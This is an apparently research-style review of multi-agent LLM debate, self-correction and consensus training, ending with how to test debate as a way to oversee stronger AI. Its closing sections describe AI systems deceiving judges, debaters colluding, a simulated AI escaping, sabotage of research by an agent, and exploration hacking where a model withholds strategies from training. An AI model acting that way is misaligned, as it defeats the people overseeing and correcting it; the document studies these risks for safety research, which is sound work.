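| Three Mistral | 44.4% → 39.4% | 33.6% → 24.4% | 43.6% → 46.4% |
| One GPT-4o-mini, two Llama | 66.2% → 64.4% | 65.0% → 68.0% | 88.4% → 92.8% |
| Two GPT-4o-mini, one Mistral | 74.6% → 72.4% | 82.8% → 80.8% | 93.4% → 93.0% |
| One of each | 66.6% → 65.4% | 57.8% → 63.4% | 86.8% → 90.2% |

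Across all ten groups and three tests, accuracy fell in 21 of 30 comparisons. It fell for every group on the common-sense questions but rose for six of the ten in maths. One possible reason is that agents can check the steps in a calculation, but a wrong answer about common sense may sound as reasonable as the right one. However, Choi and colleagues found that discussion did worst in arithmetic and maths, so the evidence on this point conflicts.

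Agents switched from right to wrong answers more often than from wrong to right. They were most likely to abandon a right answer when neither of the other two agents agreed with them. Some that kept their right answer in the first round abandoned it in the second.

Giving in to a majority can be reasonable. In the example with three independent agents that are each right 60% of the time, an agent that disagrees with both of the others is right only 40% of the time, so it should switch. The majority's agreement is weaker evidence when the agents make the same mistakes, as copies of one model often do.

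Giving in to a majority also cannot make the vote worse by itself, because if two of three agents already hold the wrong answer, the vote is wrong whether or not the third joins them. For accuracy to fall, the discussion must have broken up some correct majorities or turned three-way splits into agreement on a wrong answer. Conformity therefore explains only part of the drop, and the agents must also have accepted bad arguments from a minority.

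The researchers tried to make the agents care more about being right by telling them that each right answer would earn a payoff and that they should maximise it. They were following political scientists, who have found that a small payment for correct answers makes people's survey answers less partisan. The agents gave up right answers about as often as before, and in many cases more often. But they were only told about the payoff, and no training rewarded them for earning it, so the result doesn't show that real incentives would fail.

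### Making discussion worth its cost

A group of agents that starts with more varied answers is more likely to have the right one among them. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have the model write more answers than there are agents, then start the discussion from a selection with as many different answers as possible. The selection needs no training, but generating the extra answers takes more compute.

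This selection discards how often the model gave each answer, which is the information a vote uses. Suppose a model writes ten answers. Six are A, the right answer, and the other four are B, C, D and E. A vote among all ten picks A. A discussion among five agents with different answers starts with one vote for each, so the agents have to work out from the arguments that A is right. The selection is more useful when the right answer is rare, because a vote would fail anyway. Zhu and colleagues found discussion more effective on harder sets of questions, where the answers vary more to begin with.

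The proof that starting with varied answers helps assumes that a discussion with more distinct answers is at least as likely to succeed as one with fewer. This is plausible for hard questions but doubtful for easy ones like this example. In a comparison at equal compute, the method has to beat a vote among all ten answers, not just five.

Their other remedy is for agents to state their confidence from 0 to 10, so that others can give more weight to the more confident agents. In the urn model, this would make right answers count for more if agents were more confident when they were right. In ordinary small models, confidence is barely related to being right. Bertalanič and Fortuna found that between 79% and 96% of first-round confidence scores were the maximum of 100. When Ministral's agents discussed GSM-Hard problems, they were right 14% of the time and reported 98% confidence on average.

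Zhu and colleagues therefore train the model to report its confidence accurately. If w is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, the reward is proportional to log w for a right answer and log(1 − w) for a wrong one. For an answer that is right 70% of the time, the average reward is proportional to 0.7 log w + 0.3 log(1 − w), which is highest when w is 0.7, so the model does best by reporting its true chance of being right. They also reward right answers in the discussion, so that the model can learn when to trust others.

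They report that their methods consistently beat both ordinary discussion and majority vote on six sets of reasoning questions. This is the most promising remedy because it addresses the assumption that makes talking useless in the urn model. But training that rewards right answers could also improve a model that never talks, and voters can weight their votes by confidence without a discussion, as Carro and colleagues did with panels of people. To show that talking helps, one would have to compare discussion with a confidence-weighted vote by the same trained model, using the same number of tokens.

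Passing on fewer messages mainly saves tokens. When Bertalanič and Fortuna let each Qwen agent read two peers instead of nine on GSM-Hard, token use fell from 18,240 to 8,251 and accuracy stayed about the same (59.7%, compared with 58.8%). Agents that revised alone used even fewer tokens and were slightly more accurate. They cite another method that cuts the tokens used in discussion by up to 94.5% by filtering out redundant messages. A saving that large would answer the objection that discussion uses too many tokens, but discussion would still be worthwhile only if it were more accurate than a vote.

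Using different models should help if they make different mistakes. In a small test by Du and colleagues, ChatGPT solved 14 of 20 maths problems and Google's Bard solved 11, and together they solved 17. But in the larger tests in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, GPT-4o-mini alone scored 74.8% on common-sense questions, 82.6% on MMLU and 93.2% in maths, and only one mixed group beat any of these scores after discussion. It did so by 1.4 points in maths, which is within the margin of error. A user who knows which model is strongest would do about as well by asking it once.

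Giving copies of one model different roles is cheaper than using different models, but the results are mixed. Choi and colleagues found that discussion among Qwen agents with roles such as doctor and psychologist scored 84.2% on medical questions, compared with 82.4% for a vote, a difference of five questions out of 272. With roles such as mathematician and lawyer, discussion scored 80.3% on grade-school maths, far below the vote's 93.7%.

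### Larger and newer models

The few experiments with larger models gave similar results. Choi and colleagues ran three GPT-4 agents on four tests, and three rounds of debate beat voting on only one, by 0.6 points. Debate also changed the accuracy of three copies of GPT-4o-mini by less than a point on every test.

A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters conformed even more than the small version. Bertalanič and Fortuna found that its agents adopted the most common answer 95.4% of the time on GSM-Hard. The agents gave up none of their right answers, but the group scored 58.6% after discussion, compared with 63.0% when its members revised alone. Discussion seems to have lowered accuracy by making the agents agree too soon and stop looking for new answers. At least one agent had the right answer for 59.9% of the problems after discussion, compared with 70.0% after revising alone.

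All of these models are far behind the strongest ones of late 2026, which reason at length before they answer. Bertalanič and Fortuna leave open how such models would behave in a discussion. They might be better at checking another agent's argument, which would give right answers the advantage that the urn model leaves out. But a model that can check an argument well may also find its own mistakes, leaving less for the others to correct. Each agent's private reasoning would also make a discussion use many more tokens, which could instead go toward more independent answers or a longer attempt by one agent.

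A simple majority vote also requires answers that can match, so it can't be used for a biography, a summary or a research plan, which no two agents will write identically. Choi and colleagues tested discussion on summaries of 30 news articles, and a standard score for overlap with human summaries barely changed. That score counts shared words and can miss a corrected fact. In tests by Du and colleagues, biographies written by agents did become more accurate after discussion. So far, the evidence on discussion for open-ended writing comes from small tests and older models.

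## Does arguing with others make a reasoner more self-critical alone?

Someone who corrects a mistake because a partner points it out may make the same mistake the next day. Much of the evidence that argument improves reasoning comes from tests with the partner still present, so it can't show whether the improvement lasts.

### Children who disagree about a glass of juice

Piaget's conservation tasks test whether a child understands that an amount stays the same when it looks different. An experimenter fills two identical glasses with juice, pours the juice from one into a taller, thinner glass, and asks whether the amounts are still equal. Young children often say the taller glass has more.

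In 1975 the psychologists Willem Doise, Gabriel Mugny and Anne-Nelly Perret-Clermont asked children who failed this task to share juice fairly with two children who passed it. The glasses had different shapes, so the children had to work out together what was fair. When the researchers later tested the children alone, those who had shared the juice were more likely to have improved than those who hadn't.

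Those children could have copied the right answer from their partners. Gail Ames and Frank Murray ruled this out in 1982 by pairing children who were both wrong, but in opposite ways. For example, one child might say that the taller glass has more juice, and the other that the wider glass does. Each pair had to agree on an answer. Other children encountered the opposite answer without arguing about it, for instance by pretending to believe it. The children who argued improved more than the others. This is some of the best evidence for sociocognitive conflict, the idea that disagreement pushes learners to change how they think.

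Disagreement can also make children's reasoning worse. In 1992 Jonathan Tudge had children predict which way a balance beam would tip, without telling them whether they were right. After working with a partner, some used a less advanced rule than they had before.

These studies do test children alone, but on tasks much like the ones they argued about. A child who now understands the juice task has learnt something that lasts, but may be no more likely to question an answer about something else.

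### Groups that solve what individuals miss

David Moshman and Molly Geil (1998) gave 143 college students a logic puzzle called the selection task. In a typical version, four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Solvers must say which cards they need to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel has an even number on its other side. Most people choose E, often with 4, but the answer is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule.

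Only 9% of the students who worked alone chose the right cards, compared with 75% of the 20 groups. Majority voting can't explain the difference, because if each of five people has a 9% chance of being right, the majority will be right less than 1% of the time. Members who knew the answer and persuaded the rest can't fully explain it either, because only 38% of five-person groups (43% of six-person groups) would include someone who knew it. Some groups probably found an answer that none of their members would have found alone. The 9% comes from only 32 students, but other studies of the task report similar rates.

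The students gained much more from discussion than language models usually do. But their success in groups doesn't show that they would approach the next puzzle more critically by themselves.

Experiments by Trouche and colleagues in 2016 suggest that arguing with others wouldn't make many people more self-critical when they reason alone. The experiments presented participants' own arguments to them as if they were someone else's. One problem described a shop that sells apples, none of them organic, and asked what follows about the fruit in the shop. The right answer is that some of the fruit isn't organic, but it is tempting to say that none of it is. Among participants who didn't notice that the argument was their own, 56% rejected it in one experiment and 58% in another.

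### Three years of practice

Deanna Kuhn and Amanda Crowell (2011) come closest to testing whether arguing with others has a lasting effect on solo reasoning. In their three-year programme, middle-school pupils argued about social issues by instant message. Pupils who agreed worked in pairs, and each pair argued against a series of pairs from the other side. They could reread the exchanges and think of better replies. A comparison group discussed issues as a class and practised writing essays.

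All the pupils then wrote essays alone on new topics. Those who had practised arguing wrote better arguments and were more likely to deal with the other side's case, even though the comparison group's practice was closer to the test. The developmental account predicts this result.

However, a pupil can raise an objection just to dismiss it. The essays show that the pupils had learnt to consider what an opponent would say, but not that they had become better at noticing when they were wrong. A researcher would also find this hard to check, because social issues rarely have a definite right answer.

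### Models that overlook their own mistakes

Revising an answer without outside feedback is called intrinsic self-correction. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) cites 2023 work by Jie Huang and colleagues in which models often failed to improve their reasoning this way. That work predates models that reason at length before answering, so it is weak evidence about current models.

*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) ran a test much like that of Trouche and colleagues. The same error appeared either in a message from somebody else or in the model's own output, and models corrected it far less often in their own output. The benchmark calls this difference the self-correction blind spot. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) reports that the blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models. For Claude Sonnet 4, it was 41.4%.

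Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%, which would leave it at about 7%. Words such as "but" and "however" also helped, though less. The models could therefore find most of these errors but didn't check for them unprompted. *Self-Correction Bench* suggests that this is because their training data contained few examples of writers correcting themselves.

Reasoning models write "wait" without being told to, but doing so rarely changes their answer. *First Try Matters* (2025) examined what eight of these models wrote after first reaching an answer. More than 90% of their reflections confirmed that answer, and usually fewer than 2% replaced a wrong answer with a right one. The models also reflected more on easier problems than on harder ones.

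The 2% figure may understate how self-critical these models are. A model that is right the first time on 90% of problems has only the other 10% to correct. If it reflected once on each problem and fixed a fifth of its errors, only 2% of its reflections would be corrections. The count also leaves out errors that a model catches before it reaches its first answer.

According to *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a study by Li found that weaker models corrected a larger share of their errors than stronger ones, probably because stronger models no longer make the easy mistakes and those that remain are harder to find. In *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026), small models became less accurate when their self-correction went beyond a certain length, though models may also write more when a problem is too hard for them.

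It is hard to tell how self-critical the reasoning models of 2026 are, because a model that doesn't improve its answer when asked to revise it may be unable to find its errors, or may already have fixed those it can find. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) tested reasoning models but acknowledges that its tests don't isolate the effect of reasoning training.

A model may also explain a mistake well without having learnt from it. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* asked six frontier models to explain their errors, and found that the explanations didn't always match the same models' accuracy and confidence in separate sessions.

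### An argument inside one model

Reasoning models may do something closer to debate than these counts of corrections suggest. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) propose that these models reason better by simulating an exchange between several viewpoints. They gave 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and other subjects to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and four ordinary models. They then used another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to look for four conversational behaviours in the models' written reasoning.

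The table compares QwQ-32B with an ordinary model built on the same base. Each figure is the difference between the two models in the share of solutions that showed a behaviour more than once, adjusted for the problem and the length of the solution.

| Behaviour | What counts | QwQ-32B's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | "Why...? Because..." | 45.9 points |
| Perspective shift | Moving to a different idea or approach | 37.8 points |
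| Conflict of perspectives | "Wait, that can't be right..." | 29.3 points |
| Reconciliation | "So perhaps both are true if..." | 34.4 points |

DeepSeek-R1 led the ordinary DeepSeek-V3 by smaller but still large margins of 34.5 points for question and answer, 21.3 for perspective shifts and 19.1 for reconciliation. In one chemistry problem, DeepSeek-R1 interrupted itself to object that a molecule wasn't benzene. DeepSeek-V3 worked through the same problem without questioning any step and gave a wrong answer, which it called "a reasonable estimate".

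DeepSeek-R1 showed most of these behaviours more often on harder problems. The apparent conflict with *First Try Matters* may arise because Kim and colleagues counted behaviours in the whole solution, while that paper covered only the text after the first answer. On a hard problem, most of the arguing may come before the first answer.

To test whether the correlation between conversational wording and good reasoning is causal, the researchers also changed a model's internal activity. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks this activity into many features. One of the 32,768 features in a small version of DeepSeek-R1 responds to expressions of surprise, such as "Oh!", mostly in conversations. The researchers strengthened or suppressed this feature while the model worked on 1,024 Countdown puzzles, which involve combining given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. For example,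 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

Strengthening the feature raised accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8%. Suppressing it made the model's reasoning less conversational but lowered accuracy only to 23.8%, so conversation seems to have contributed little to the model's normal performance on these puzzles.

Strengthening random conversational features raised accuracy by 4.2 points more than strengthening random non-conversational ones, so the effect wasn't just a result of disturbing the model. This difference is much smaller than the 27.7-point gain from the surprise feature, so most of that gain may come from something particular to that feature.

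### Different viewpoints or ordinary checking

With the surprise feature strengthened, the model checked its result against the target nearly six more times per puzzle and backtracked nearly one more time. In a game where most attempts fail, a model that keeps checking and trying again should do better even if it has only one point of view.

Kim and colleagues estimated how much of the gain came from checking, backtracking and two other problem-solving habits. In their statistical model, the effect through these habits was 0.066 and the direct effect was 0.228, so the habits account for about 22% of the total. The direct effect is whatever didn't pass through the four habits as Gemini counted them, so it could include better checks as well as more of them, or a greater willingness to try unusual combinations.

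The definitions also overlap. Suppose the model that wrote the flawed proof about divisibility by 12 then writes, "Wait, that can't be right, because 12 divides 36 but not 6." This counts as a conflict of perspectives, but it is also a single reasoner checking a claim against an example.

To look for distinct viewpoints, the researchers asked Gemini to count the voices in each solution, describe each voice's personality and expertise, and identify which voice wrote each part. Voices in the reasoning models' solutions differed more in expertise and in most personality traits, particularly agreeableness. They tested the method on 1,196 human debates with the speakers' names removed. Gemini's estimates of the number of speakers correlated strongly with the true number (0.86), and when there were two speakers, it attributed 82% of the words correctly.

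This shows that Gemini can tell different people apart, but not how it would treat one person thinking aloud, who may sound bold when suggesting an idea and cautious when checking it. A transcript of a mathematician working alone would be a better comparison, because it has one speaker and plenty of self-correction.

Kim and colleagues take no position on whether these solutions are discussions among simulated people or a single mind imagining a discussion. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, go further and claim that the conversational structure "causally accounts for" reasoning models' advantage on hard tasks. The original study, which Evans and Agüera y Arcas also worked on, doesn't support so strong a claim. Its steering experiment used a small model and one kind of arithmetic puzzle, and its comparison across 8,262 problems was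 observational.

A model that finds its own errors unprompted is self-critical whether or not it has several viewpoints. If ordinary checking is enough, developers can train a model to do it without debate.

### Learning from dialogues and monologues

Kim and colleagues also tested what happens when a model learns to reason in dialogue. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen-2.5-3B, a small model with no training in following instructions, on Countdown puzzles. Nine-tenths of the reward was for the right answer and the rest for the right format. Over 250 steps, accuracy rose from near zero to about 58%, and questions and conflicts became more frequent in the model's reasoning, although they weren't directly rewarded. The model hardly became more likely to reconcile conflicting approaches, so it was mostly replacing one with another instead of combining them.

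Before reinforcement learning began, the researchers then trained some copies to imitate dialogues and others to imitate monologues. A larger model wrote the dialogues, in which two, three or four characters solved a puzzle together, and the researchers chose 600 that reached the right answer. The larger model also wrote the monologues, which solved the same puzzles in a single voice.

| Model | Training steps | Dialogue first | Monologue first |
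|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 40 | 38% | 28% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 70 | 11% | 5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 150 | 40% | 18% |

A Qwen copy with no head start had reached only about 6% by step 40. The two Qwen versions in the table later reached almost the same accuracy, so the dialogues helped Qwen learn faster but didn't improve its final accuracy much. The Llama versions did not end up with similar accuracy.

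All these models were tested alone, so this experiment is one of the closest machine counterparts to Kuhn and Crowell's. But the dialogues and monologues differed in more than the number of voices. In the published example dialogue, the characters reach 20, notice that they need 32, and recalculate. The monologue for the same puzzle goes straight to the right answer and confirms it. If these examples are typical, only the dialogues taught the models how to recover from a failed attempt. A fairer comparison would use monologues with the same false starts and corrections.

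The models that learnt from dialogues about puzzles were also quicker to learn to recognise false political headlines than models with no earlier training on the puzzles. The comparison didn't include models trained on monologues, so it doesn't show that dialogues transfer better than monologues.

### Rewarding a model for agreeing with its group

A model can also learn from discussions among its own copies. In *DEBATE, TRAIN, EVOLVE*, Srivastava, Bi and colleagues (2025) wanted the benefit of group discussion without running several models for every question. Their agents each answer a question and, unless they all agree at once, discuss it for up to five rounds. Each agent must say why its own answer could be wrong and find a flaw in two others' reasoning. It may change its answer only if it adds a new step of reasoning. On GSM-Plus, a set of harder school maths problems, these instructions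 cut from 28% to 13% the rate at which agents copied a wrong answer without new reasoning.

The researchers then train one model on the results without an answer key. The model gets 2 points for matching the group's final answer, 0.5 for the right format and up to 0.5 for being brief. The table gives averages for six models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters.

| Test | One answer before training | Discussion by three agents | One answer after training |
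|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 80.8% | 83.0% | 83.8% |
| GSM-Plus (harder maths) | 57.6% | 64.1% | 66.5% |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 80.2% | 83.3% | 83.3% |

The trained model alone did at least as well as the group on average. A second round of discussion and training raised accuracy by less than a point at best and often lowered it.

These gains last without a partner, but they may have little to do with argument. Before training, the program removes the parts of each discussion that are purely debate, and the reward depends on the group's answer, not on how the group reached it. In a test with three Qwen models, training only on questions where the agents had first disagreed gave an average of 62.3% on GSM-Plus, compared with 66.7% for training on all questions. The full set was larger, which may explain the difference, but the models evidently also learnt from questions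 that nobody had argued about. Isolating the effect of argument would require a comparison with training on a vote taken before the discussion.

The reward for brevity may even discourage visible self-criticism. It is 0.5 × e^(−L/120) for an answer of L tokens, so a 120-token answer gets 0.18 points and a 360-token answer 0.02. A model that wrote out and checked its doubts would lose a little reward unless doing so made its answer match the group's more often.

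*Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) uses a similar method, Multi-Agent Consensus Alignment, which trains a model to prefer reasoning that agrees with the group's consensus, again without an answer key. The paper reports that single-answer accuracy rose by 23.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and that self-consistency, or how often repeated attempts agree, rose by 27.6% on GSM8K.

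Consistency is useful when a model usually gets a problem right and makes only occasional mistakes. But if most copies accept the proof about divisibility by 12, this kind of training will favour their reasoning over that of the copy that tried n = 6, and may make the model more confident in the shared mistake. The paper suggests that future work could make better use of minority answers.

### Rewarding a model for judging a disagreement well

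Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, train a model by rewarding correct answers rather than agreement. The model writes eight solutions to a maths problem. The training program picks one with the most common answer and one with the second most common, then presents one as the model's own earlier reply and the other as another agent's. The model has to find where they conflict, explain which steps are wrong, and either defend its answer or switch. It gets +1 for a correct final answer and −1 for an incorrect one. It is rewarded in the same way for the eight initial solutions, so it practises both solving problems and judging disagreements.

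The researchers explain the benefit by extending the urn model of discussion, in which an agent that reads n answers adds n balls to an urn of A balls. The agent now also adds m balls of its own after examining the arguments. If b of these stand for the right answer on average, and p is the share of right balls before the exchange, the expected new share is:

p + (b − pm) / (A + n + m)

Suppose an agent starts with five balls, has three answers to read and p = 60%. It adds two balls based on its own examination, which favours the right answer 80% of the time. Then b is 1.6, and the expected share rises to 0.6 + 0.4/10 = 64%. If its examination is no better than its first answer, b equals pm and the share stays at 60%. Talking helps only if the agent can judge the arguments better than it could answer the question. The gains shrink in later rounds because each new ball changes the share less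 as the urn fills.

The next table shows average accuracy on four sets of maths problems. The first figure in each cell is for a model trained only to solve problems alone, and the second is for one also trained to judge disagreements.

| Model | One answer | Vote of five before discussion | Vote of five after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 30.8% → 32.3% | 32.8% → 34.1% | 33.6% → 35.8% |
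| Qwen3-4B | 51.1% → 52.4% | 52.8% → 54.2% | 52.9% → 57.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 52.7% → 56.3% | 54.2% → 56.7% | 53.6% → 61.6% |

Training on disagreements helped most when the model had others' answers to read. It also improved the answers the model gave alone, but this result is less certain because the models that practised disagreements received more training overall, and two of the four problem sets contain only 30 problems each. When the researchers cut the 4B model's training from 200 steps to 125, its vote after discussion still scored higher than the fully trained comparison model's (55.8% against 52.9%), but its vote before discussion scored slightly lower (51.8% against 52.8%). Extra training alone therefore doesn't seem to explain the benefit for discussion, though it might explain the benefit for solo answers.

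The 4B model also seems to have become more discerning. After one round of discussion, it corrected wrong answers more often on all four sets and abandoned right answers less often on three of them. Another model's average rating of its critiques rose from 3.2 to 3.7 out of 9, which is still poor.

The skill carried over only weakly to other subjects. On four tests of common sense, medicine and people's preferences, the vote before discussion scored 1.7 points higher after training on disagreements, but discussion then added only 0.2 points. For summaries of news articles, discussion worsened a standard score with or without this training.

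### Lasting self-criticism in people and models

Kuhn and Crowell's pupils became better at a task they did alone, and they did better than pupils who had practised that task directly. No experiment with models shows this as clearly. Kim and colleagues found that dialogue worked better than monologue, but their models imitated dialogues written by another model and never answered an opponent themselves. Liu and colleagues' models did have to respond to an opposing answer, but they mainly became better at responding to others.

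Better solo answers are also weak evidence of self-criticism, because the models may just have learnt more mathematics. The essays are weak evidence too, because pupils can answer an opponent's points without doubting their own. Both kinds of test measure the final answer or essay, not how often the reasoner finds its own errors.

Where researchers have looked at this more directly, both people and models are better at finding an error when it seems to be somebody else's. The causes may differ. Mercier and Sperber think people are lazy about checking their own reasons because other people will check them, while *Self-Correction Bench* attributes the models' weakness to a lack of self-correction in their training data. If that is right, practice in self-correction might help a model more than it helps a person. Showing a model its own answer as if it came from someone else might also have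 some of the benefit of a real opponent, but a critic without the necessary knowledge of primes will miss a flaw in a proof about them, whoever is named as the author.

The developer's choice of reward also matters. Kenton and colleagues (2026) rewarded a critic for winning votes, and it learnt to object to right answers as well as wrong ones. Liu and colleagues instead reward a model for keeping a right answer as much as for abandoning a wrong one, which is closer to what a self-critical reasoner has to do. But their method needs an answer key, and debate is meant for questions that don't have one.

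The children in Ames and Murray's pairs improved although nobody told them the right answer. They could realize that both of their answers were wrong from their own experience of pouring and measuring things. If two models give different wrong answers and neither can check the facts, training them to match their final consensus will reward whichever wrong answer they agree on.

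## What evidence would show that verification by debate works

Most experiments on judged debate compare it with only one or two alternatives, and few train the debaters to win. This lets proponents blame failures on weak debaters and sceptics attribute successes to easy comparisons. Researchers could avoid this by deciding beforehand which result would count against debate.

### The same budget for every method

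A developer who can afford a debate could spend the money on a different check. For the same cost, debate should mark the same answers more accurately than each of these alternatives:

- direct judgement, with extra time for the judge to think
- open consultancy, in which the solver defends the answer it chose
- single critiques, of which the budget may buy several
- a majority vote, in which the solver answers the question several more times and the developer accepts the original answer only if it matches the most common one

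Elasky and colleagues found that a single critique gave most of debate's benefit with fewer resources, so a fair test would compare a debate with as many independent critiques as the same resources allow. If the critiques did as well, that would be evidence against debate but not against using a critic. If a majority vote did as well, there would be no reason to use debate or critiques on that kind of question. When the judges are human, the resources counted must include their time, which grows with every round they read.

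Debate should also lower the false acceptance rate without raising the false rejection rate. If judges reject more wrong answers but also more right ones, debate may just have made them more suspicious. A developer could get that effect by telling judges to be strict, so the result would count against debate unless debate still worked better than strict instructions.

### How large the test has to be

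Suppose that half of the answers are wrong. After consultancy, the judge accepts 50% of the wrong answers and rejects 10% of the right ones, so its accuracy is 70%. Debate lowers false acceptance to 40% and leaves false rejection at 10%, which raises accuracy to 75%. The number of judgements needed in each group is:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies. Setting z₁ to 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and setting z₂ to 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The result is:

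n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.21 + 0.1875) / 0.05² ≈ 1,250

Groups of this size are also large enough to test the two error rates, since each contains about 625 wrong answers and 625 right ones. The same formula requires about 385 wrong answers per group to detect a fall in false acceptance from 50% to 40%. About 565 right answers per group are enough to rule out a rise in false rejection of more than five percentage points, if there is really no rise.

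The formula assumes that the judgements are independent. If each person judges m debates, and the correlation between any one person's judgements is r, researchers need to multiply n by 1 + (m − 1)r. With ten debates per person and a correlation of 0.05, the required number of judgements rises from 1,250 to about 1,800. A similar problem arises when many people judge the same few debates.

Comparing debate with its four alternatives requires five groups and a total of 6,250 independent judgements. At ten minutes each, that is about 1,040 hours of work. Carro and colleagues collected 507 human judgements over five experiments. Their groups typically had about 90 people, which is only enough to reliably detect a difference of about 20 points or more between two groups.

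Tests with AI judges can be much smaller than tests with human judges, because the same AI judge can assess each answer under every method without remembering its previous attempt. If exactly one of two methods leads to the right verdict on 15% of the answers, about 470 answers are enough to detect a five-point gain in accuracy. But such a test doesn't show how debate affects people.

A small experiment that finds no significant difference is only weak evidence against debate. Finding no difference at all with 1,250 judgements in each group would be real evidence against it, because the margin of error would be about 3.5 percentage points, making a five-point gain very unlikely.

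### Debaters that have learnt to win

Researchers should repeat these comparisons after training the debaters against the judge, and should fix the length of training in advance, as a developer without an answer key would have to. If false acceptance kept rising during training, or the solver's accuracy peaked and then fell, debate would have failed to stop the debaters from exploiting the judge. Kenton and colleagues (2026) found that debate largely prevented this in mathematics, but only with a word limit on the critic.

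Another test would have one debater try to mislead the judge. The debater could simply be told to deceive, but a harder test would train it with a reward for every wrong verdict and match it with an honest opponent that had as much training. The test should include dishonest solvers, which try to get wrong answers accepted, and dishonest critics, which try to get right answers rejected.

The case for debate would be weaker if the misleading side did better with an opponent than without one, or if it won most debates on some recognisable kind of question. Researchers should therefore publish the judge's accuracy on each kind of question as well as the average, because the average can hide a weakness that a trained debater would exploit.

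### A wider gap between judge and debaters

Debate might also work now but fail as the debaters become more capable than the judge. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied this with Elo ratings, a system from chess. A player rated E₁ has the following expected chance of beating a player rated E₂:

1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

Players with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of winning, and a player who is 400 points behind has a 1 in 11 chance. Each model had a general rating from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots, and separate ratings based on its performance in four games.

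In the debate game, two debaters argued for opposite answers over three rounds, and the judge couldn't see any source text. Together, the debaters counted as the judge's opponent and won if the judge chose the wrong answer. On three of four sets of questions, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters did not cause more wrong verdicts. This is encouraging, but more capable debaters also argued better for the truth, so the result doesn't show what happens when only the dishonest debater improves.

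Engels and colleagues then estimated how well a chain of overseers would work, where a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which checks a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed for the chain to work. The table shows their estimates when the final model's general rating is 400 points above the first overseer's.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
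| Debate | Choose the right answer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI from escaping | 9.4% |

Debate's large apparent lead over the other games comes mostly from chance, because a judge who guesses is right half the time, while random players almost never win the other games. On a scale where guessing scores 0 and a perfect judge scores 100, debate's 51.7% is only about 3. As the gap grows, success in the other games falls further, whereas debate's flattens out near 50%, where the judge is no longer useful.

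The estimate is also an extrapolation. The models in the debate experiment had general ratings from 1103 to 1377, so no judge was more than 274 points behind its debaters. Each set had only 20 questions.

A better test would give one judge increasingly capable pairs of debaters and compare its accuracy after each pair's debate with its accuracy when there is no debate. If debate's advantage shrank towards zero, it would be a poor way to supervise systems much more capable than people, however well it worked on current ones. Engels and colleagues warn that advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge, so researchers should instruct both debaters to do this in some trials.

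### The premises of a safety case

A safety case sets out the reasons and evidence for believing that a system won't cause serious harm in its planned use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, by Marie Buhl and colleagues, outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research by producing false results. The agent works in an offline datacentre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back a research paper. The company then resets the datacentre. Developers train the agent with a protocol such as prover-estimator debate and keep training it while it is in use.

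The case has four main premises, each of which needs different evidence.

| Premise | Evidence needed | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Training has taught the agent to play the debate game nearly as well as possible | A proof that good players exist within realistic computing limits, levelled-off training curves, and evidence that the agent has tried the most rewarding strategies | Nobody knows how to get reliable evidence of the last kind |
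| An agent that plays this well is rarely wrong | A proof that debate gives the same answers as a full examination of every argument, and trial debates that measure human judges' errors | It is unclear how few errors are few enough, and whether real arguments are stable |
| The agent doesn't become less honest in use | Checks that training continues often enough and updates every copy | This works only where a few errors can't do much damage |
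| The remaining errors can't cause a disaster | Expert analysis of how many bad actions sabotage would take, and a calculation of how many the agent could get away with | Misleading but technically true papers could do harm slowly |

The first premise still lacks evidence about exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying a strategy so that training can't reinforce it. For example, a debater might never use a strong counterargument, to keep it hidden from people. The training curve would level off as if the model had nothing left to learn. Among other checks, Buhl and colleagues suggest freezing Alice, the prover, and training Bob further. If Alice's reward doesn't fall much, that is some evidence that she wasn't holding back.

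Developers can't test the second premise by comparing the agent's answers with the truth, because they don't know the truth. They would instead have to show that debate matches an ideal procedure in which simulated human judges consider every argument and counterargument, which is impractical to run, and that this procedure is itself usually right. Experiments with judges test only part of this premise. Elasky and colleagues describe their work as testing a narrower requirement, that debate gives a weaker judge more accurate verdicts.

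The calculation for the fourth premise depends on how errors are distributed. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in each run, 1% of them are bad, and sabotage takes 30 bad actions in one run. If the errors are independent, the chance of 30 or more in a run is less than one in a million. But the average would also be 1% if the agent took 30 bad actions in every third run and none in the others. Developers therefore need evidence that errors are rare and that they don't cluster in particular runs. Resetting the datacentre stops errors from accumulating across runs, but the agent could still concentrate them in one.

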